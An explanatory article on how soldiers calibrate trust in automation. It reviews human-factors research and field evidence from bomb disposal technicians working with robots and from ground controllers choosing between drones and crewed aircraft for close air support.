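# How far soldiers trust robots, drones and automated weapons: evidence from the field

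## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured in the field

Armed forces now use robots to approach suspected bombs, drones to watch and strike from overhead, air-defence systems to distinguish missiles from aircraft in seconds, and software to recommend targets. All these machines sometimes fail, so the people who work with them have to judge, often quickly, when to accept what a machine does, when to check it and when to do without it. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, discuss this judgement as trust in automation. They call a person's trust calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the machine performs in the situation at hand.

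Overtrust means trusting a machine more than its performance in that situation warrants, and undertrust means trusting it less. In war, overtrust can lead a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft because a computer classified it as a missile. People also die from undertrust, though less visibly, when a technician walks up to a bomb that a robot could have dealt with or a crew holds its fire against a missile that its system had identified correctly. Undertrust also wastes equipment that an army has bought and carried to the front.

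### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Much later work uses this definition. The agent can be a person or a machine. Both conditions matter because someone who knows exactly what a machine will do has no need to trust it, and someone who loses nothing when it fails is not putting much trust in it.

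Reliance is whether the person then accepts the machine's output, checks it, overrides it or leaves the machine switched off. Lee and See distinguish it from trust. In their model, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and circumstances limit whether the person can act on that intention. In one of their examples, operators trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. The reverse can happen in air defence. A crew may distrust its system's identification of an incoming object but rely on it anyway, because the object will arrive before anyone could confirm what it is. An observer who saw only the launch would wrongly conclude that the crew trusted the system.

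In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) looked for this gap in 17 active-duty military aviators. The aviators performed a simulated flying task with four subtasks, each with automation available. The researchers varied the automation's reliability between 70% and 90%, gave the aviators standard trust questionnaires, and logged how long each one left the automation on. Neither a general propensity to trust technology nor the trust rating after a trial predicted use. But the aviators turned subtasks over to the automation more often when those subtasks changed quickly, as in tracking, and they followed more of the prompts to switch it on when their workload was high.

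Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use, but the wider literature also suggests that the link is weak. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail to correct someone: their stated belief may not change, it may change in the right direction but too little, or it may change while their behaviour stays the same. In the third case, a soldier would answer correctly in a classroom but still use the machine as before.

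### Misuse, disuse and two biases

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as the neglect or underuse of it. Lee and See later connected these to trust, arguing that overtrust may lead to misuse and that undertrust, which they call distrust, may lead to disuse. Their examples are civilian. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

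Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on false alarms. When the danger is rare, an alarm set to miss nothing will go off mostly for harmless things, and people learn to ignore it. They used the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating functions without regard for how people will then perform, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may stem from a decision that a designer or manager made years earlier.

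Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without checking it against other available information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two usual forms. Errors of commission occur when a person follows a wrong direction from the machine, and errors of omission when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Omission is easy to overlook because nothing on the screen is false. A medical experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both. Correct alerts from the prescribing software cut participants' errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people who had no software. An air-defence display that fails to mark a threat can lead its operator to make the same kind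 of error.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants judged whether a photograph contained a camouflaged soldier and then saw a decision aid's answer. Participants preferred their own judgement even though the aid was more accurate. In a forecasting study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost more trust than people who saw a human make the same mistake.

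Both of those experiments made people choose between their own answer and the machine's. Love and colleagues instead let 89 people estimate the mix of two colours in a display, see a machine's recommendation, and answer again. If A is the first answer, R the recommendation and B the second answer, the weight a person gives to the advice is (B − A) / (R − A). It is 0 for someone who ignores the machine and 1 for someone who adopts its answer. Most participants' behaviour fitted a simple average of their own estimate and the machine's, which is a reason not to assume that people naturally trust or distrust machines. Many military decisions, such as whether to fire a missile, do not allow such a compromise because they have no intermediate option.

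### In the loop and on the loop

The form reliance takes depends on how control is divided between the person and the machine. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army's air defenders, reproduces a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that runs from no computer assistance to a computer that ignores the operator. The fifth step is control in the loop, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. The sixth is control on the loop, also called supervisory control, where the computer acts unless the operator vetoes within a limited time.

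If an operator in the loop does nothing because they are distracted or undecided, the weapon does not fire, but if they are on the loop, it does. Overtrust therefore shows up as a quick press of the approve button when the operator is in the loop, and as a failure to act when they are on it. A crew can also switch between the two arrangements. For example, an operator of the Patriot air-defence missile who changes from semi-automatic to automatic mode against a ballistic missile hands control to the computer. Hawley and colleagues warn that people in a supervisory role tend to lose their grasp of the situation and, over time, their skills, both of which they would need in order to step in.

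### Why an average accuracy figure cannot calibrate anyone

In an invented example, a decision aid labels vehicles as hostile or not. It is right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 60% when the enemy is jamming its sensors. Its operator accepts 90% of its labels in both conditions and cannot tell right labels from wrong ones. Over some weeks the aid produces 2,000 labels, 200 of them under jamming.

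| | Clear conditions | Jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Labels produced | 1,800 | 200 |
| Right, and the operator accepts | 1,539 | 108 |
| Right, and the operator rejects | 171 | 12 |
| Wrong, and the operator accepts | 81 | 72 |
| Wrong, and the operator rejects | 9 | 8 |

The operator relies on the aid too little in clear conditions and far too much under jamming, although the overall figures match closely. Over the whole period, the aid's average accuracy is 91.5% and the operator accepts 90% of its labels. In clear conditions, the operator rejects 171 correct labels. Under jamming, the operator accepts 72 of the aid's 80 errors. Jamming accounts for a tenth of the work but nearly half of the errors the operator accepts.

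*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, recommends two measures that expose the problem: how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. This operator accepts 90% of correct labels and catches 10% of incorrect ones, both in clear conditions and under jamming. Someone who rejected 10% of labels at random would score the same.

The aid's average accuracy also depends on where it is used, even when the software stays the same. If the unit moves to a sector where the enemy jams half the time, average accuracy falls to 77.5%. A test range with no jamming would give a figure of 95%, which would mislead everyone who relied on it at the front. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes calibration as a matter of whether trust and reliance track a system's capability under the conditions that users actually meet. The operator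 lacks what Lee and See call resolution and temporal specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

Knowing both figures and being able to recognise jamming would help the operator a good deal, but would not settle every case. Whether to accept a label with a 60% chance of being right depends on how well the operator could identify the vehicle unaided, and on whether it is worse in that place to hit the wrong vehicle or to let a hostile one pass.

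Operators may not learn from experience how far to trust a system unless they find out whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants adjusted their reliance on a language model's advice to its real reliability when they saw the correct answers, but found no significant adjustment when they did not. Reliance also began high, at 83% on the first trial of one experiment. The participants were not soldiers and their lives were not at stake, but the finding is relevant to war because the correct answer there often comes late or never, as when a drone operator does not find out what was in a vehicle.

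### What interviews, questionnaires, logs and inquiries can show

Interviews are the best way to learn why soldiers use or avoid a machine. Soldiers can explain why they left it in its case, what workaround they invented, or which failure turned the unit against it, and they can raise things that researchers would not have thought to include in a questionnaire. But the people interviewed are usually few, they are the ones willing to talk, and they remember striking episodes better than routine ones. Researchers can therefore establish from interviews that something happens, but seldom how often.

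Questionnaires reach more people and allow comparison between groups, but their quality varies. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, catalogued thirty ways to measure trust and found that researchers most often wrote their own scale, frequently with a single question on how far the respondent trusts the system. According to *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, memory, and knowledge of how the task turned out, can affect the ratings people give afterwards.

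A larger difficulty is that calibration is a relation between trust and performance, and a questionnaire measures only trust. If 70% of a battalion's soldiers trust a drone, we can't tell whether that is too much or too little without knowing how well the drone works and where. Surveys about imagined scenarios, including the survey experiments with cadets and officers, also leave out the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition, because the respondents are not at risk.

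Logged behaviour comes closest to measuring what matters. A system can record each acceptance, each override and the seconds before it, and if someone later establishes the right answers, the two rates from the jamming example can be calculated. This is easiest in trials, because the organisers know the right answers. But logs don't record why someone acted. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can make the same decision to rely on a machine even if only one of them thinks highly of it. In the logs, the rushed air-defence crew would appear to think highly of its system, but it might not. The difference affects the remedy, because better training in the system's weaknesses would do little for a crew that already knows them and lacks only time.

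Accident inquiries have access to evidence that no outside researcher gets, including recordings, orders and the testimony of everyone involved. The good ones examine causes well beyond the operator's actions. *Not by widgets alone* (John Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) traces the crews' shortcomings in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

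Inquiries are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable than it was once the outcome is known. After investigators learn that an aircraft was friendly, the signs that it was friendly stand out, and a crew that accepted the computer's classification looks careless. But the crew saw those signs mixed in with many others and had perhaps a minute to sort them. A fairer test would measure how often crews that accepted a similar classification, with similar information, turned out to be right. Inquiries are rarely set up to count those correct decisions, because nothing went wrong.

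Inquiries also find overtrust more readily than undertrust, because overtrust can cause an accident that somebody has to explain. When soldiers trust a system too little, a robot may stay in the truck, or an officer may double-check a correct recommendation until the target has gone, and usually nobody investigates. Even when someone dies, the report will probably name the bomb as the cause and may not mention the unused robot. One exception is a case involving Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, which Kahn and colleagues discuss as harm from a bias against automation. The number of inquiries that blame overtrust therefore doesn't show which error soldiers make more often. Better sources on undertrust are logs of rejected advice that proved correct, and people who can describe what they chose not to use.

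## Bomb disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan

Bomb disposal technicians regularly choose between sending a robot to a device and walking up to it themselves, and some have explained how they choose. In 2007, homemade bombs caused more than 70% of American combat casualties in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan. By about 2010, the US military had some 3,000 ground robots in the two countries for scouting and clearing explosives. For her doctoral thesis, *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 members of the military's explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) teams about working with these robots.

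### What the robot does on a call

An EOD team typically has three to eight members. On a roadside bomb call they stop their truck at a distance, and an operator drives the robot to the suspected device, steering by camera images sent over a radio link or fibre-optic cable. The whole team, including junior members, discusses the images before the team leader decides what to do. The operator may then use the robot's arm to pull the bomb apart or place an explosive charge beside it, which the team detonates from a distance. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) lists reconnaissance and the delivery of explosives as the robots' main jobs, and notes that a technician usually controls them remotely for both.

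When the robot can't do the work, the team leader puts on a bomb suit and walks up to the device. Someone may also have to walk out if the robot gets stuck, loses its connection or gets tangled in the shock tube, the thin line that carries the firing signal to a charge. Insurgents sometimes watched from nearby, waiting to set off the bomb by remote control or shoot at whoever approached. Even a robot that couldn't finish the job made the walk safer. Marshall, a team leader, told Carpenter that he was much less likely to get killed if he knew what was on the ground before he went to see it himself. Carpenter gave all her interviewees pseudonyms.

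Carpenter calls the robots semi-autonomous, but their automatic functions were modest, such as folding the arm into a preset position for travel. The robots did not work out whether an object was a bomb or which part was safe to pull. Technicians operated them by remote control and had to trust only that the battery would last, the link would hold and the arm would move as commanded.

### What the technicians said about reliability

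Carpenter recruited her interviewees in 2011 through Facebook, LinkedIn, email and fliers, but referrals from other participants worked best. She had invited anyone with military experience of ground robots, but her first contacts were in EOD, as was everyone who took part. The 22 men and one woman had served an average of 13 years. Fifteen were in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marines. Each received $35.

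Each person filled in a short questionnaire, then talked with Carpenter for about 40 minutes in a coffee shop or over Skype. She had twelve prepared questions and added others during the conversation. She asked how the team divided its work with the robot, which story they remembered most, and how they felt about the robot they had worked with longest. She and a colleague analysed the transcripts separately and compared their results, and two serving EOD members reviewed the findings. One of them, Jeremy, had said of robots that "you always have problems with them", but when he read this back he asked her to change "always" to "can".

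Other operators were less forgiving of their robots' faults. Sarah described losing the video link for two or three seconds and no longer knowing which way the robot was facing. Aaron had seen robots spin in circles on the way to a bomb for no reason he could find, and said that if his team felt anything towards the robot, it was mostly "anger and frustration". Mino's robot ran out of battery or swerved into walls, and he had little confidence in it in a real emergency.

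The same group overwhelmingly valued the robots and thought a team should send one instead of a person whenever possible. These views are compatible because the technicians judged particular robots for particular work, rather than trusting or distrusting robots in general. Jeremy considered one older model good enough for some work in the United States but too slow and bulky for Iraq. He considered its successors adequate for most incidents in Iraq. Brady said that each robot had its own quirks, such as looser or tighter controls. Lee and See call this fine-grained kind of trust "resolution". The technicians also worked around known failures. Some taped tools to the robot's claw, and Sarah learned to stop, turn the cameras and get her bearings before driving on.

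They could make such distinctions partly because many failures were obvious at once, such as when the picture froze or the robot drove into a wall. But the thesis contains no log of how often each robot failed, so nobody can tell whether Mino's low opinion was accurate. Some interviewees also worried about relying on robots too much, warning that a team that always used one would get too little practice at solving problems without it.

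### Names, mascots and loss

All 23 defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical device, but many also named their robots. Brady called his "Elly" and coaxed her along while taking explosives apart. Wade had a "Fido". These names are invented too. Carpenter explained to Holland Michel, in *The Professor of Robot Love*, that the EOD community is so small that a robot's real name might have identified its operator. Connor's team slept in its truck for much of the week, and its youngest member named the robot "Danielle" so that he would have a woman to cuddle with at night. Connor described the naming as a joke that kept up morale. In Jed's experience, a younger team named its robots and an older one never got round to it, which suggests that naming depended more on the team than on how far anyone trusted the robot.

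Some of what looks like affection was also self-interest. Wade looked after Fido as carefully as he did his team members because, he said, if something happened to the robot, "it was your turn". When a bomb destroyed one of Jed's robots, he felt angry, then a little melancholy, then glad that the robot had taken the blast instead of the team. He called it a "poor little fella", but he was angry partly because losing it put him a step closer to having to get out of the truck.

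Several technicians described the robot as an extension of themselves. David called it an extension of his hands, and Simon said you could tell an operator's attitude from the way the robot worked. Carpenter later told Holland Michel that operators often felt frustration, or even personal failure, when a robot failed, even when they were not at fault. This may matter more for calibrating trust than the names do, because an operator who takes the blame for a faulty machine could go on trusting it too much. The thesis did not test this, but lists the effect of such feelings on behaviour as a question for later research.

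### Whether attachment changes decisions

The study became widely known for a different claim, that empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield. PBS NewsHour published a 2013 article under that headline and presented the claim as Carpenter's conclusion. University of Washington Magazine quoted her as saying that if you feel emotionally attached to something, "it will affect your decision-making".

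The thesis reports nearly the reverse. According to its summary of the interviews, the danger to a robot "was reported to not affect operator decision-making". In the discussion, Carpenter writes that she had less information on whether social interactions with robots strongly influenced decisions, and she recommends studying this further as robots change. Her remark to the press is best read as a prediction. It is reasonable if robots become more lifelike, but her interviews do not establish it.

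Brady came closest to supporting it. When Carpenter asked whether danger to the robot had ever affected his decisions, he answered "yes and no". He would send the robot and risk losing it if nobody knew what pulling on a part would do. He was reluctant because he had spent months getting used to one machine and would have to do the same with its replacement. That is a sensible concern, since a team that keeps its robot out of needless danger may be protecting the person who would otherwise have to walk to the next bomb.

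Attachment would distort a decision if a technician held back a robot that could have done the job and a person took the risk instead. Neither the interviews quoted in the thesis nor the two press articles describe such a case.

The press coverage instead offers stories of mourning. PBS NewsHour quotes Carpenter as saying that soldiers told her they had held a funeral for a robot, though no funeral appears in the interviews quoted in the thesis. The story of a 21-gun salute for a small robot at Taji, in Iraq, comes from a pseudonymous Reddit comment that University of Washington Magazine reprinted. *Soldier and Robot Interaction in Combat Environments* (Kolb, 2012) retells another story, about a Navy technician who carried the remains of a robot called "Scooby-Doo" into a repair shop in Iraq in 2005. He turned down a new robot because he wanted the old one back. His distress may well have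 been real, but he had kept using Scooby-Doo on bombs until one blew it to pieces. Stories of grief can't show that soldiers keep their robots out of danger, since the robots being mourned had already been sent into it.

Kolb surveyed military robot users, most of them in the Army, to measure their attachment to their robots. Carpenter gives the number of respondents as 746. Kolb expected soldiers to bond with their robots and combat to strengthen the bond, but the respondents showed little or no tendency to bond under any conditions. In most cases, they would not have hesitated to lose a robot to save a life. The survey is better evidence than the anecdotes, but it relies on what people say they would do, and many of the respondents flew drones or did other work outside bomb disposal.

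The way EOD teams divide their work gives another reason to doubt the popular claim. The operator, who cleans and repairs the robot, has the most opportunity to grow fond of it. But the team leader decides whether to send it, and is usually the one who has to put on the bomb suit if the robot stays behind. That gives the team leader a strong motive to send the robot, even if it has a name. Marshall remembered his delight whenever the robot finished a job and he didn't have to wear the suit.

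None of this proves that attachment to robots never put anyone in danger. Carpenter's interviewees volunteered, and many reached her through one another, so they may have held similar opinions. Their profession prides itself on protecting people, so a technician who had once risked a colleague to save a machine would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. Carpenter's twelve prepared questions did not include the one about danger to the robot, so we can't tell how many people would have answered as Brady did. Even if 23 technicians chosen at random had all truthfully denied ever sparing a robot, as many as one technician in eight might still have done it (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The interviews do show that people who name their robots may still be quite ready to lose them, but they included only two sailors, too few to show whether the Navy differs from the Army.

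### Leaving the robot behind

In at least one documented case, a technician took the risk himself partly because he doubted the robot. *You Want Me to Use THAT Robot?* (Yagoda, 2013) recounts the experience of Timothy Johns, a Navy senior chief petty officer supporting a route clearance platoon in Baquba, Iraq. The platoon reported a possible bomb inside a house where people had already been walking around. Johns went in without a robot and found two pipe bombs under the stairs, joined by detonating cord. The device exploded as he turned to leave. He later said he hadn't used the robot because people had been moving in and around the area and because the robot's reliability was "sporadic inside compounds and buildings".

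This looks like undertrust, but the account omits how often the robot managed to do useful work indoors, which would settle the question. If it nearly always failed there, Johns was right about the robot, and his mistake was to treat earlier footsteps as a sign of safety. If it worked half the time, sending it first would probably have been worth the attempt despite its unreliability, because the alternative was sending a person. A failed attempt would have taken time, and perhaps a walk to fetch a stuck robot, whereas a successful one would have shown him the pipe bombs from outside the house.

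Undertrust of this kind is also hard to correct, because a technician who leaves a good robot in the truck never sees what it could have done. Low expectations formed on an early model might therefore outlast that model. Yagoda, drawing on a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, says the military rushed robots into the field while they were still in development and gave users too little training.

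Persuading technicians to trust robots more might not help. In Yagoda's experiments, people judged from profiles whether they would use a robot for a given task. Higher trust made them more willing to use a robot, and the results suggest it can lead them to pick one that lacks the right equipment for a dangerous job. The participants had nothing at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the field.

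### How much autonomy technicians wanted

Engineers have long seen bomb disposal as a promising use for more autonomous robots. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* argues that more autonomy could make tasks much faster and let one technician run several vehicles at once.

The technicians who discussed improvements with Carpenter mostly wanted a more capable robot that remained under their control. They asked for hands that could grip like a person's, and for better sound and pictures. Jed's ideal was a "full human avatar" that he could operate remotely and that had all his own abilities. Omar, who had talked with manufacturers at exercises, liked having some automatic functions but did not want any of them to start without an order. For example, he was glad that a robot could turn itself upright after falling over, but he wanted it to wait until he told it to. The quoted interview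 doesn't give his reason, but a robot that swings its arm to right itself beside a bomb could easily knock the bomb.

These interviews date from 2011, and technicians who have since used robots with more dependable automatic functions might set different limits on what a robot should do by itself. Omar's rule also makes it harder to address the most common complaint in the interviews, lost connections. A robot that drove itself back into radio range would save someone a dangerous walk to fetch it, but it would have to start moving when its operator could neither see what it was touching nor tell it to stop. A team could address this by deciding on each call, before the robot sets off, whether to turn this function on.

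## Ground troops and armed drones overhead

A bomb disposal team drives its own robot and can see many of its faults. Infantry who call for an air strike depend on an aircraft that someone else flies, and if it is a drone, the crew may be in Nevada. When the enemy is close, the troops also depend on that crew not to hit them by mistake.

Armed forces call such strikes close air support. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, the term applies when friendly troops are so near the target, whatever the distance, that aircrew and ground forces must coordinate in detail to hit the right thing and avoid fratricide. On the ground, a joint terminal attack controller runs this coordination. *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), a NATO standard, defines the controller as someone qualified to direct aircraft in close air support and provide terminal attack control, which includes clearing a pilot to release a weapon. A forward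 observer can call for and adjust supporting fire and pass on information, but is not qualified under the standard to control the attack itself.

The US Air Force's armed drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. A pilot and a sensor operator flew each one remotely, watching the ground on video and talking to the controller by voice. The drones did not choose targets, so trusting a Reaper meant trusting its crew, whom the controller had probably never met, as well as the aircraft and its data link.

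### The survey of controllers and observers

In 2014 and early 2015, the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked US controllers and observers whether they would rather have a crewed aircraft or a drone. About 450 people from all the services took part (Macdonald and Schneider 2018, *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*). The researchers recruited them at bases from California to North Carolina, and through veterans' groups and controllers' social media sites (Schneider and Macdonald 2016, *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*). It was a snowball sample, in which participants lead the researchers to others.

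The questionnaire presented scenarios that differed in the danger to aircrew, ground troops, the mission and civilians. Respondents chose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in each scenario and could explain their choice in writing. Macdonald and Schneider also interviewed controllers in their units.

*Why Troops Don't Trust Drones*, a 2017 article in *Foreign Affairs*, reported the main result, that the preference for crewed aircraft was strongest when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high. Almost 90% chose a crewed aircraft in those conditions, according to a passage quoted in the reply *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) quotes a figure of 63% for when both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk.

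Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can carry out a mission effectively, from trust, the willingness to use it for that mission. Their "confidence" is close to what Lee and See call trust, and their "trust" is closer to an intention to rely. Under this distinction, a controller can think a drone could do the job but still not ask for one. Macdonald and Schneider could not find the point at which confidence turns into willingness, and they suggest that confidence may not yet have been high enough. Their scenarios measured a preference between two kinds of aircraft, which is narrower than either confidence or trust, since a controller can prefer a jet and still be quite willing to use a drone.

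### A pilot who shares the risk

In the interviews, controllers talked more about pilots than about weapons. They wanted a "warm fuzzy", meaning the reassurance of talking to a pilot who had "skin in the game" because he was flying low enough to be in danger himself. Some pictured drone crews as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional connection to the troops below. Most knew that a person was flying the drone, and a few knew the pilots personally, but they still had doubts. Macdonald and Schneider also asked about the A-10, a slow, heavily armed jet designed for close air support. Interviewees said they would rather have one with a pilot aboard than ten flown remotely.

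Controllers have some reason to want pilots to share their risk, because they can't supervise a pilot and have to guess how hard the pilot will try. But danger can also keep a pilot away. Askonas and Howard point out that one controller in the *Foreign Affairs* article said frightened aircrew won't come. A drone crew can ignore the danger to its aircraft. Askonas and Howard add that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had not shot down any fixed-wing aircraft on close air support, so the pilots whom controllers admired for sharing their risk had faced much less danger than the troops.

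The survey figures also count against the idea that controllers mainly wanted a pilot in danger alongside them. If they did, their preference for crewed aircraft should have been strongest when the aircrew were at high risk, but it was about 25 points weaker there than in the friendly-fire scenario. Many respondents were apparently reluctant to risk a pilot's life when a drone could go instead. The two scenarios may have differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that controllers valued something else about having a pilot overhead.

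The pilot's view could also have mattered. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, writes in CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) that drone crews saw the battlefield in high definition but through a "soda straw", without the wider view that would have helped them make sense of the picture. A pilot in a cockpit could take in the scene much faster, especially in an aircraft like the A-10. Moving the pilot to Nevada therefore changes both the pilot's risk and view. Even the question about ten A-10s does not separate the two, because interviewees may have assumed that all ten remote pilots would have the narrow view.

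Training is another possible explanation. More than 100 respondents named a particular aircraft without being asked, and 48% of these answers were for the A-10. The AC-130 gunship, which also specialises in supporting ground troops, came second with 13%. The F-16 got 9%, the F-15 1% and heavy bombers none, so having a crew aboard was clearly not enough to satisfy controllers. One controller wanted an A-10 pilot because such pilots trained only for close air support, and said that "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform". *Thunder Versus Lightning*, by Green and Zeckhauser, compares two crewed jets using another survey of controllers, which put the A-10 far ahead of the F-35 for close air support.

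The Air Force was trying to retire the A-10 at the time, which may have influenced the answers. A former controller told PBS that everybody was "absolutely opposed" to the plan. Macdonald and Schneider had left drone and jet pilots out of their study because pilots might favour their own aircraft, but many controllers wanted to keep the A-10, and a survey about replacing crewed aircraft gave them a chance to defend it.

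### Whether inexperience explains the preference

Colby Howard had directed both crewed aircraft and drones as a controller with the US Marines in Iraq. He and Jon Askonas blamed the preference for crewed aircraft mainly on controllers' unfamiliarity with drones. Before about 2010, they wrote, there were too few armed drones outside special operations for most controllers to have worked with one. The Marines had none of their own, so their controllers seldom trained with drones. Askonas and Howard expected the distrust to fade as controllers trained with better drones.

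Macdonald and Schneider replied that their data showed no significant difference in preference between respondents who had directed an armed drone in combat and those who had not. The average respondent had worked with drones in only 20% of the strikes or practice runs they had controlled. Those above that average liked drones slightly more, but a difference at least that large would appear by chance 31% of the time if experience had no effect.

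Controllers had less prior contact with drone crews than with the crews of crewed aircraft. They had met the aircrew in person beforehand 12% of the time when the aircraft was crewed and 6% of the time when it was a drone, and had spoken by phone 30% and 13% of the time. Among respondents with more than average contact with drone crews, the share who preferred drones doubled, as did the share with no preference, but this result was also not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Macdonald and Schneider concluded that the preferences were strong but could change, and that more training with drones and more contact with their crews might help change them.

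These tests do not refute the argument from inexperience. If only a few respondents preferred drones to begin with, even a doubling would be hard to tell from chance. Controllers who already liked drones may also have been keener to talk to their crews, so contact might not have caused the difference. Experience should raise trust only if the drone performs well. A pilot told Askonas and Howard that the Predator of 2007 was as different from the Reaper of 2017 as the Air Force's first jet fighter was from an F-16. A controller who had struggled with an early Predator would count as experienced in this survey but might have had good reason to ask for a jet.

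Anderson and colleagues, a group of nine that included senior Predator and Reaper pilots, objected to the sample. It mixed controllers with observers, who are not qualified to direct a strike. About half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft. Special operations controllers knew drones best, but Macdonald and Schneider, citing security, had not asked respondents whether they belonged to such units. Snowball sampling also tends to recruit friends who think alike, while the significance tests assume a random sample. These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages but weaker reasons to doubt that a preference existed, because a majority close to 90% would still be a majority after correcting for a good deal of bias.

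The drone crews also questioned whether the study was about trust in machines at all. A controller talks to a Reaper pilot by voice, as to any other pilot, and a person decides when to fire. On this view, the controller is teaming up with a distant human, and only the drone crew is teaming up with a machine. The objection limits how well the survey can predict soldiers' reactions to aircraft that pick their own targets. But a controller in a firefight still has to judge whether the whole system, including the camera, the link and the people at the other end, will work.

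### What the combat record can settle

Anderson and colleagues compare the survey with what controllers did in the war against the Islamic State group, which began in 2014. In Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning so near friendly troops that the troops ran a significant risk of injury and their commander had to give explicit permission. Some strikes hit within 25 metres of them. Macdonald and Schneider define trust as the willingness to use a drone, and by that definition these strikes plainly show trust.

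The Sirte figure does not contradict the preference they found, however. They asked which aircraft a controller would choose when troops were in danger, while the Sirte figure gives the share of Reaper strikes in which troops were in danger. Controllers who would have picked a jet nine times out of ten could have produced the same figure if jets were seldom available. Manbij, in Syria, is better evidence, because Predators and Reapers carried out about 40% of the strikes there even though other coalition aircraft were also striking.

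Across the US military's Central Command area, which includes Iraq and Syria, Predators and Reapers flew a third of the Air Force's sorties but made only 7% of the strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016. Anderson and colleagues explain that drone crews often found a target and passed it to a jet, and that they guided jets' weapons onto targets by laser more than 1,500 times. That may fully explain the drones' low share of strikes, but the share would also be low if controllers preferred to have a pilot overhead take the shot. Determining whether they did would require a record of what controllers asked for when both kinds of aircraft were available.

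### Undertrust or a fair estimate

Macdonald and Schneider did not try to establish whether the controllers' perceptions were accurate, so evidence of undertrust has to come from elsewhere. The friendly-fire record does not provide it. Askonas and Howard count one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan in which a drone strike hit US troops, against dozens involving crewed aircraft, but they acknowledge that crewed aircraft were more numerous. Suppose that crewed aircraft had hit US troops 24 times and that drones had made 7% of all strikes, their share in 2015. If strikes by both kinds of aircraft were equally dangerous to friendly troops, we would expect about two drone incidents. The single recorded case is too close to two to show that drones were safer, and it does not support the fear that they were more dangerous.

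A controller in 2014 who expected a drone crew to be less practised at close air support than an A-10 pilot was probably right. Anderson and colleagues, who defend the drone crews, report that since September 2001 Air Force Predators had received less than 4% as much training time per flight hour as fighters. They accept that bad radios, limited weapons loads and the crews' immaturity may at times have given controllers reason to prefer other aircraft. An A-10 squadron commander told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Reapers at the Air Force's weapons school flew less training for close air support than for other missions.

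The preference for crewed aircraft therefore looks mostly like a fair estimate of the drones and crews of the time, but it was too broad. Anderson and colleagues argue that a jet is suited to destroying a building, while a Reaper is suited to attacking an enemy in an alley 30 metres from friendly troops, because its Hellfire missile has a small warhead and the bombs that jets usually carry would endanger everyone nearby. A controller who wanted a crewed aircraft for both jobs would have trusted the drone too little for the second. We can't tell how many respondents would have done so, because the survey offered only "manned" and "unmanned", and many people seem to have pictured the A-10 when they chose "manned". The answer about ten remote A-10s is the strongest sign of undertrust, since nine extra aircraft should make up for a lot of lost vision.

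### Attitudes since 2015

Controllers got more exposure to drones as daily drone patrols rose from 21 in 2008 to a peak of 65 in 2015, according to Barclay in *From air to ground, RPAs partner with JTACs to accomplish mission objectives*. Barclay also quotes a special operations controller who said that drones overhead made his side feel safer, and who valued meeting their crews in training in Nevada so that they weren't "just a voice over the radio". Anderson and colleagues cite a marine veteran of the fighting in Sangin, Afghanistan, who said his unit would not have succeeded without the Reaper. They also report that marines who had fought with Reapers overhead came home asking for Reapers of their own.

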